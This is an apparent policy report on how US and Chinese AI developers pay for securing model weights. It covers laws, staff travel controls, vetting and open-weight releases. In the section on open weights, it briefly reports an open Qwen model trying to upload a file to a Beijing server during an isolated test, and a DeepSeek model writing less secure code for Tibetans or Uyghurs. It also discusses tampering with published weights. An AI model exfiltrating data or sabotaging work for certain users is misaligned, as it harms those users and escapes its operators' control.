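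CISA is in a poor position to add more. In April, Lohn described it as short of staff after layoffs, uncertain about its leadership and disrupted by repeated government shutdowns. According to news reports, it lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. Lohn wanted Congress to stabilise CISA and the NSA's information-sharing offices, because a warning from one developer can protect the others only if someone is there to pass it on.

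The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted thought much more help was necessary, and they ranked public-private security partnerships sixth in importance. The paper calls for the government to share classified intelligence, help adapt staff vetting to AI work and invest in protection that companies can't justify commercially. It discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could benefit from such spending. Still, its central argument is sound. No private company can be expected to match the budget of a foreign intelligence service, and rivals benefit from each other's security if a thief would use one stolen model against all of them.

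### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal law on how well frontier developers must guard their weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above a set computing threshold, to publish and follow a plan that covers the security of their unreleased weights. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law lets each company choose its level of security, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less to reduce the risk of a violation.

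Under California's SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that provision. The law therefore probably won't reveal such thefts, which matter most for comparing the two countries.

New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It generally requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Lohn called the security demands in both laws generic and abstract, which seems fair. Lohn would prefer specific federal requirements for companies rich enough to meet them. If Congress won't act, CISA might be able to issue binding security directives, as the Transportation Security Administration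 has done for pipelines and railways.

Lohn also argued that AI companies should have to show they can protect their technology before they get public support, such as energy infrastructure or financial guarantees. A company could avoid this requirement by refusing the support, but that would be expensive for one building huge data centres.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, despite its name, is mainly about distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would create a public list of foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. The government could then restrict exports to those companies or sanction them.

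The bill would clear up some legal confusion. Lohn said it was uncertain whether existing laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit hostile distillation, and doubted that the bill was strong enough to stop it. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supported the bill in July, when it was still not law, but wanted changes to protect legitimate research. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced.

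A second bill would make it easier for developers to help each other. Developers can worry that sharing security information with rivals will break competition law or reveal too much. In July a bipartisan group introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Like the Huizenga bill, it would offer developers protection without requiring them to buy more security.

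Three broader bills were before Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them without mentioning a specific duty in any of them to secure weights:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
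- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

A regulator might use the powers in the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act to demand better protection against theft. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not affect what developers are spending now. Government evaluators would also need careful vetting, because spies would want to recruit someone who can test an unreleased model from inside a company.

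### Voluntary, up to a point

The United States increasingly asks for access as well. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials must protect the developer's secrets and guard against insider threats. The order expressly doesn't authorise a compulsory licence.

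By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. Hashim and colleagues likewise think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect make the administration's current approach official. A developer that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

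The September accord between Trump and six AI companies is similar. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October the new federal Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. An auditor who checks how a model behaves may learn little about who could steal it. If the audits do cover security, the companies will be paying for a check that the government wanted.

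The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. The surest way to do this is to run a separate copy on government machines. Each copy gives thieves another target, although a classified network may well be safer than the developer's own. Hackers have breached government systems before, stealing the personnel records of millions of federal workers from the Office of Personnel Management in an attack discovered in 2015.

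American agencies can also compel companies to hand over information through warrants and surveillance orders, some of them secret. Unlike in China, a company can challenge an order before an independent judge, and sometimes wins. This makes state access more predictable but doesn't eliminate it.

### Do Chinese developers get security free?

The argument that American and Chinese developers bear unequal costs is reasonable in outline. China's security services have a strong interest in keeping American spies out of DeepSeek and Alibaba. They can investigate suspicious people far more easily than a private company can, and they don't need the developer's consent. An American company that wants help with staff vetting has to find a willing agency and persuade its own employees to accept the vetting.

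The public record contains more examples of free government help for American developers than for Chinese ones. CAISI has tested American developers' products, the NSA offers free services to contractors, and the FBI has caught at least one thief. American agencies advertise these services, which partly explains the difference. The known Chinese examples are mostly rules, warnings and restrictions, and developers bear much of their cost.

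Suppose that Birch, the invented developer that gets $60 million a year from its government, earns $600 million a year from a closed model run in foreign data centres. If an export licence delays each year's new version by one month, and Birch loses that month's sales, the delay costs it about $50 million, reducing the net value of the government's help to about $10 million a year. A two-month delay would leave Birch worse off than if its government had done nothing.

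State access can also drive away customers. In early 2025 Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices over security concerns, in large part the fear that the Chinese government could access users' data. A developer can't fix this with better encryption, because customers worry that the company will have to obey a legal order. American companies face a milder version of the problem in Europe, where some customers worry about American surveillance law.

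When a government gains access to a developer's systems, the developer's loss depends on what it keeps secret. Moonshot would lose little if officials copied weights that it was about to publish. ByteDance, which keeps its models closed, could lose a lot if officials passed its weights or methods to a state-backed competitor. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but ByteDance can't rule it out by improving its security, and any sensible estimate of its exposure should include the risk.

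## What do restrictions on AI staff cost each side?

China requires some of its leading AI researchers and executives to get permission before they travel abroad. The United States has no equivalent rule for staff at private AI companies, so American developers protect what their employees know mainly by vetting recruits and limiting access. Most of the burden in China falls on employees, who lose the freedom to travel and to take foreign jobs. American developers bear most of the burden themselves, and turning recruits away hurts them because so many of their best researchers are foreign.

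### China's measures, in order

Chinese officials have long controlled foreign travel by people who handle sensitive information. State-owned companies are known to hold senior executives' passports, and nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers have faced travel limits for years. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) cites a 2023 Reuters finding that civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises faced tighter limits on private trips. Since 2025 similar controls have reached private AI companies, partly through published rules and partly through instructions that only anonymous sources have described.

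| Date | Measure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff who work on AI models surrender their passports | Anonymous report; unclear whether the company or the state gave the order |
| March 2025 | Officials warn leading AI founders and researchers against visiting the United States | Anonymous report |
| 26 May 2026 | Selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval to go abroad | Anonymous report |
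| 1 July 2026 | Outbound investment rules restrict sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports | Published law |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit rules, issued on 31 July, let officials bar people who break technology-export rules from leaving | Published law |
| 28 September 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Anonymous report |

Nothing later seems to have become public by early December 2026.

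Bloomberg described the travel approval requirement in May, in a story that ThePrint ran as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). The requirement applies to some founders, researchers and executives, whom officials choose for their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer. Some engineers at private companies were already reporting their trips to the authorities, but they didn't necessarily have to wait for permission. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that researchers at other private companies are also surrendering their passports. It credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's story describes that practice only for state executives and Communist Party officials.

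In September China extended the requirement to the families of certain AI and chip executives. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a later Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times, reports that these relatives need approval even for short trips and that officials plan to add names to the list over time. Bloomberg's sources didn't know whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list. The rule is probably meant to keep spouses and children at home so that executives who travel have a strong reason to come back.

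The travel approval requirement is probably real. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg have described a policy that grew steadily stricter over 18 months, and the government has since published rules with a similar aim. But all of this reporting relies on unnamed people, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered Bloomberg's questions in May. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people need approval.

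The outbound investment rules are public. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe them as China's first systematic regulation of its companies' investments abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes the part about staff, which covers sending technical personnel abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging foreign training, where these relate to prohibited exports. Without this part, a company that can't export a technology might instead send the engineers who understand it abroad.

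### Who can be barred under the exit rules?

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the exit rules on 29 June, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of the 19 articles have nothing to do with AI. Article 4 sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in translation:

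| What the person did | Who decides | Length of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
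| Broke export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No term stated |

The last row matters most to AI staff and is the only one with no maximum length for the ban. An engineer who breaks the technology rules could in principle be banned for longer than someone who committed a crime abroad.

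Lawyers disagree about how much the article allows. Song and Guan (2026), also of Han Kun, argue that officials can stop people only if they have broken a rule, not merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, reads the article as a clear basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific law has been broken. Song and Guan's reading fits the text better, although the words "or other regulations" leave the list of offences open. The dispute may not matter much in practice, because the 2013 law behind the rules already lets State Council departments stop anyone who might endanger national security.

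An engineer could break these rules accidentally. Song and Guan warn that cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and even conversation might count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They advise companies to keep written records and, before a trip, to set clear limits on what core technical staff may discuss, which would add paperwork for employers. The commerce ministry's October proposal to control 23 AI technologies would also give staff more rules to follow.

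Officials must normally tell a barred person in writing why they can't leave China and how to appeal. They may skip this if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people might find out only at the airport. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its wide powers only after there were cases. China's internet regulator has tried to calm the public by saying the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

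The travel approval requirement does not come from the exit rules. Song and Guan say the rules create no new approval system, and Article 4 doesn't mention families. The requirement must rest on older powers, company rules or informal pressure. In one respect this is worse for the people affected, because someone who is refused a trip may have no written decision to appeal.

### The Manus affair

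Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and had moved to Singapore by the time Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company. Chinese officials investigated the deal and barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. Beijing reversed the sale, and *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) dates the order to April 2026.

Meta's purchase of Manus probably led officials to tighten existing travel limits rather than introduce them. News reports often give the purchase as a motive for the limits, but DeepSeek's staff were reportedly giving up their passports nine months before Meta announced it. In May, Bloomberg's sources said the travel approval requirement wasn't necessarily linked to Manus, though preventing leaks was an important goal. Officials' fears of losing technology and talent grew after the purchase, according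 to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised Bloomberg's September story.

The affair also showed Chinese founders that moving a company's headquarters abroad may not be enough to escape China's restrictions. Manus was legally Singaporean, but its founders were still Chinese citizens whom officials could stop at the border.

### What do the limits protect?

Travel limits mainly protect what people know. A listed researcher can't move to a laboratory in California, and foreign intelligence services have fewer chances to approach that researcher abroad. Chinese officials also feared that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips, according to The Decoder. They were presumably thinking of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested at American request in 2018.

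Restrictions on staff don't stop remote intrusions, since a hacker can break into Alibaba's servers without meeting an Alibaba employee. They also don't stop a disloyal employee from sending a short description of a training method from home. They might catch a courier carrying weights on hard drives, but most of their cost goes toward protecting algorithmic secrets rather than weights.

The limits also don't stop developers from losing staff to rivals inside China. Over the past year, more than 100 senior AI engineers and executives left the country's leading internet companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main model team, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. From the government's point of view, the knowledge stayed in China, but ByteDance still lost it to a competitor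 that may be at least as dangerous to its business as OpenAI.

### Have the expected costs appeared?

Researchers who can't travel miss conferences and informal contacts. They can still read published papers, but they may not hear which experiments failed or why a method is harder to use than it looks. In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li at the Singapore research school RSIS calls this the "tacit layer" of knowledge. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris and that another founder had cancelled a trip to the US on Beijing's instructions. No study seems to have measured the effect on research, and these two cases provide little evidence about it.

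Hiring may also become harder. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. So far, however, a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China, according to *The returnees* (Liu, 2026). *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times commentary that CNA ran, says more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. But both articles appeared by July 2026, before the exit rules took effect and before the reported extension to families. Many of the people they describe must have decided to return before hearing of the travel approval.

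China struggles to attract foreign AI researchers. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one had gone the opposite way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). This is weak evidence against the travel limits, because the figure is from 2025 and language, pay and politics would produce a large imbalance even without them.

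Bloomberg suggested in May that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a young engineer in Hangzhou sees a 20% chance of later wanting a foreign job that would be worth an extra $3 million over a career. If being on the list would block that move three times out of four, then

**Expected loss = 20% × $3 million × 75% = $450,000**

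The engineer can avoid this loss by leaving now, or can ask a Chinese employer for higher pay to offset it. Someone already on the list can do neither. The limits therefore hurt established researchers most, while employers may cover part of the loss for new researchers.

There seems to be no documented wave of early departures. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports alarm among ordinary citizens and foreign businesses before the September rules, including a Beijing resident whose social media was full of warnings, but this is evidence of anxiety rather than emigration. An effect would take years to become visible, because the people with most reason to leave early are students and junior engineers, whose absence nobody would notice yet.

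### How American developers handle the same risk

American developers rely heavily on foreign researchers. The 38% figure for top researchers with Chinese first degrees dates from 2022, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 new researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China, according to The New York Times. That year the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did.

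This supply may be shrinking for reasons unrelated to weight security. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the usual visa for skilled workers. OpenAI can easily afford the fee for a researcher who earns millions, but a start-up may not be able to.

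Developers can't stop employees from travelling or joining a rival, and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. They can screen people before hiring them and control what employees see afterwards. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of the threat of Chinese espionage. Even requiring staff to report foreign trips would help a little. Prosecutors said a colleague of Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, scanned Ding's office badge while Ding was in China.

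Vetting tends to flag many more innocent people than spies, because spies are rare. If ten of a company's 10,000 employees would steal for a foreign government, a check that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 208 people, about 200 of them innocent. If investigators look harder at anyone with family in China, most of the innocent people they flag will be of Chinese origin. American law generally forbids private employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, so a company that applied this extra scrutiny crudely could face lawsuits as well as resignations.

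The United States has some experience of suspicion driving researchers away. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. In its last months, the sociologist Yu Xie and co-workers surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, and 61% said they had thought about leaving. Most of them presumably stayed. But Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer-vision researcher, moved from UCLA to Beijing in 2020, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs attributes the move partly to suspicion in America and partly to lavish Chinese funding.

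Prominent researchers have moved from Western to Chinese AI companies, contrary to the same article's claim that there have been no high-profile moves. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic but stayed in the United States, joining Google DeepMind, and attributed about 40% of the decision to leave to Anthropic's hostile statements about China.

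### Would security clearances work?

Some Americans want much stricter controls. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for extreme vetting, security clearances and much less freedom to leave. Gekker and colleagues made a more moderate call for vetting adapted to AI work.

A standard American security clearance would be a poor fit for AI staff. The government grants clearances only to citizens, with rare exceptions for limited access, and investigations can take many months. A company also needs a government agency to sponsor its staff.

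The cost of requiring security clearances would depend mostly on how many jobs needed them. A hypothetical laboratory might have 1,000 researchers, 400 of them ineligible because they aren't citizens. If only the 50 people who handle the raw weights needed clearances, the laboratory could probably find enough citizens among its existing staff. If the 700 people who know its important training methods needed them, it would be at least 100 people short, even if every citizen passed. Clearances are therefore much more realistic for protecting weights than for protecting training methods.

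American researchers with security clearances would also face some of the restrictions that Chinese researchers do. Clearance holders generally have to report private foreign travel, and some need approval in advance. They can give up the clearance and take another job, but a Chinese researcher probably can't escape the travel approval by resigning, because officials decide whom to restrict based on people's importance to the country, not just where they work.

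### Who pays?

| Cost | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost trips and foreign jobs | Listed employees and some of their relatives | Few people, unless clearances spread |
| Checking staff | Largely the state, with some work for employers | Mostly employers |
| Fewer people to hire | Employers, if recruits stay away or leave early | Employers, plus the applicants they reject |
| Higher pay to make up for restrictions | Employers, for new recruits with other options | Employers |

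The travel approval might even save a Chinese developer money in the short run. If foreign companies can't hire its best engineers, the developer has fewer competing offers to match. The saving can't be very large, because Chinese companies are also bidding against each other. ChinaTechNews reports pay packages of up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year for elite specialists.

China can also restrict the movement of AI staff with less harm to its research than the United States could. It has few foreign researchers to drive away and a growing supply of people trained at home. A Hoover Institution and Stanford study found that China was producing frontier researchers who had never trained, worked or published abroad (reported in Hsiao 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*). An American developer that shut out foreigners would lose a large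 part of its staff.

China's restrictions leave it vulnerable in recruiting researchers who are still in the United States. A Chinese engineer at Google considering a job in Beijing now has to consider that the Chinese government might not let them leave again, and might restrict their spouse and children too. If that persuades even a modest number to stay, China's effort to keep its secrets at home will have made hiring easier for American developers.

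## Does publishing a model's weights remove the need for security?

Publishing a model's weights removes the need to keep those weights secret. For example, nobody needs to steal a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download from Hugging Face, the website where most developers post open weights. But the developer still has to protect its next model, its training data, its unpublished methods and its customers' data, and make sure that nobody tampers with the weights it publishes. Publishing therefore saves Chinese developers less on security than it seems to, and some of them keep their best models closed.

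### What is left to protect

Once a model's weights are published, they no longer need protection from theft, because stealing a file that anyone can download for free does the developer no harm. Theft can still do harm if it happens before publication or involves files the developer hasn't published.

| What the developer holds | After it publishes its latest model |
| --- | --- |
| Models in training | Still secret |
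| Models on sale but not yet published | Secret for days or weeks |
| Training data | Usually still secret |
| Methods | Partly public |
| Customers' data | Still secret |
| The published file | Public, but the developer must protect it from tampering |

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. Moonshot AI released more than most developers do. When it published Kimi K3's weights in July, it also released a technical report and three pieces of software it had used in training. One of them made the model process prompts about 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast on Nvidia's H20 chip. Spies no longer need to steal any of this, but a developer chooses what to put in a technical report. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot credits K3's efficiency partly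 to better training data, which it did not release.

Customers' data needs the same protection whether or not the model is open, as DeepSeek's exposed database showed.

Tampering is a bigger worry for an open developer than for a closed one, because the open developer would itself distribute the altered model. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if even one weight does. Users who get the same hash from their copy know that it matches the developer's, so they can detect tampering on a copycat website. The hash doesn't reveal tampering by an intruder who altered the weights before the developer computed it, or who took over the account where the developer posts both the weights and the hash.

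Foreign users already have doubts about Chinese models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Lohn cites a CrowdStrike finding that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. Neither case shows that an intruder had altered the model, but a customer can't easily tell sabotage from a developer's choices or an accident of training.

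### Twelve days of secrecy

Moonshot's two latest flagship models show how short the period of secrecy can be:

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch through Moonshot's apps and API | 16 July 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Weights public | 27 July | 4 November |
| Time between the two | 11 days | 12 days |
| Time the model existed before launch | Unknown | Unknown |

*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that Moonshot published the K3 weights in July. In its Kimi launch post, Moonshot promised to release the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face.

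A rival who stole K3.1 Pro on launch day would have had it 12 days before everyone else. An earlier theft would have gained more:

**Longest head start = time from finishing the model to launch + time from launch to publication**

Moonshot does not seem to have disclosed when it finished either model. Its blog says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. A useful model therefore existed for some time before the public heard of it. If Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro six weeks before launch, a thief could have had a head start of at most 54 days, or 24 days if breaking in took a month.

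The thief would also have gained little capability for ordinary commercial purposes. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the main training run, and K3 was already free. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 55.95%. The improvement in hacking was much larger, from 33% to 81% on one test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). An intelligence service might therefore have cared more about those few weeks than a business rival would.

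Even so, it would be foolish to have 100 specialists work for a year, as in RAND's SL4 attack, just to get one file 54 days early. Lasting access would be worth more, because an intruder who stayed inside Moonshot's network could copy each new model as soon as it was ready. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. If the six-week guess is right, it had a finished but unpublished model for 54 of those days, and presumably had unfinished ones for the other 46.

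Moonshot may also have a version that it never intends to publish. Constantin reports that the company removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot could hardly know the first figure unless it had trained and tested a version that scored that high. If it kept that version, it has an unpublished model that is better at hacking than the one it released.

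### Who publishes their best models?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI publish the weights of their leading models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names all three as open-weight competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance publishes some smaller models but keeps its strongest ones closed. Alibaba has published some models and kept others closed in the same year.

| Developer | Strongest models | Other models |
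| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Open within two weeks of launch | Mostly open |
| DeepSeek | Open so far, mainly under the permissive MIT licence | Open |
| Z.AI | Open, including GLM-5.3 | Mostly open |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max open; its successor Qwen4-Max closed | Smaller Qwen4 models to follow as open weights |
| ByteDance | Closed | Some open |
| OpenAI | Closed | The gpt-oss models of August 2025 are open |
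| Google | Gemini closed | Gemma open |

Two American companies don't fit the pattern of OpenAI and Google. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and makes most of its money selling chips used to run AI. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

OpenAI and Google save almost nothing on security by publishing their smaller models, because even one closed flagship model requires guards, isolated networks and vetted staff. A Chinese developer saves a significant amount only if it publishes its best model quickly.

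### Are Chinese developers closing up as they near the frontier?

The best evidence that Chinese developers are starting to withhold their weights is Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on 16 November. Alibaba did not publish the weights but promised smaller versions soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). However, Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first of Alibaba's Max models to have public weights, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba therefore returned to its earlier practice after one open release, which is weaker evidence of a trend than if it had always published its flagship's weights.

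Qwen4-Max's performance doesn't seem to explain why Alibaba kept its weights private, either. The model came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Stan gives it 48.5, well behind the open Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Alibaba has not explained its decision. The most likely reason is commercial, since its large cloud business can earn money from a model that only Alibaba can serve.

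Moonshot, by contrast, published K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule, 12 days after the model launched. At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time a soon-to-be open model had scored so well against frontier models.

DeepSeek has chosen a middle course. On 3 December it published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek will compare a new model with the best ones already available, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes for the Chinese business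 outlet Yicai:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

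DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in the same document, and the policy doesn't rule out publishing even an L3 model. But the policy makes DeepSeek more likely to sell access to a model for months while keeping its weights secret. Such a model would need much the same protection as an American one. A model's tier also depends on competing models. If Moonshot publishes a stronger one, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1, which would weaken the case for keeping it closed.

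The Chinese government could restrict the release of open-weight models. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent as models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Officials were also reportedly talking to Alibaba and ByteDance that month about limiting access to models. Yet in a speech on 17 July Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi went on to stress security and control, and concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these with openness.

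There is no general move away from open weights yet. Developers that stop publishing their weights will have more to protect, but how much more depends on what others publish. A thief who stole Qwen4-Max today would gain little for coding, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is free and at least as good on several tests. Alibaba's weights would become a much better target if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing theirs too.

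### Why give the weights away?

None of the developers mentions theft in its published reasons for releasing model weights. Moonshot said that open weights make advanced AI easier to obtain, encourage innovation and give users more privacy and control over their data. DeepSeek's reasons include academic research, economic innovation, transparency and a stronger defence for society as a whole. The last is its only reference to security, and seems to mean that many people can find and fix dangers in a public model. Neither company has said that publishing lets it spend less on security.

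Control over data probably matters a lot to foreign customers. Lohn observed that even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Running a model this way also lets companies use Chinese models without sending their data to China.

A downloaded model is also hard to take away. Wang (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, a commentary on the Chinese portal iFeng, describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it took both models offline worldwide for 18 days. Wang argues that companies such as the coding start-up Cursor, the legal start-up Harvey and Thomson Reuters have moved to Chinese open models partly because they fear losing access in this way. The fear is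 reasonable, though Cursor moved in March, before the shutdown, and price must have played a part.

A shortage of chips is another plausible reason, though this is an inference from the developers' circumstances. A closed developer must supply the computing power for all its customers. Several foreign cloud companies, including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, offered Moonshot's K3 on their own hardware from the day it was published, so Moonshot gained users abroad without needing chips to serve them. Huawei also announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Ascend chips, so publication helps domestic chipmakers develop their software.

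### What does publication cost?

Those cloud companies don't necessarily pay the model's developer, and it can be hard for the developer to get even credit. Cursor released its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and developers found out within a day from a model name in its technical logs. According to Wang, K2.5's licence required products earning more than $20 million a month to display the model's name prominently, and Cursor was earning about $167 million a month.

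Developers may try to recover some of this money. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese companies could start charging cloud platforms to host their open models. Large cloud companies might well pay, since a developer can sue them, but a licence won't deter a customer who runs the model privately from using it without paying.

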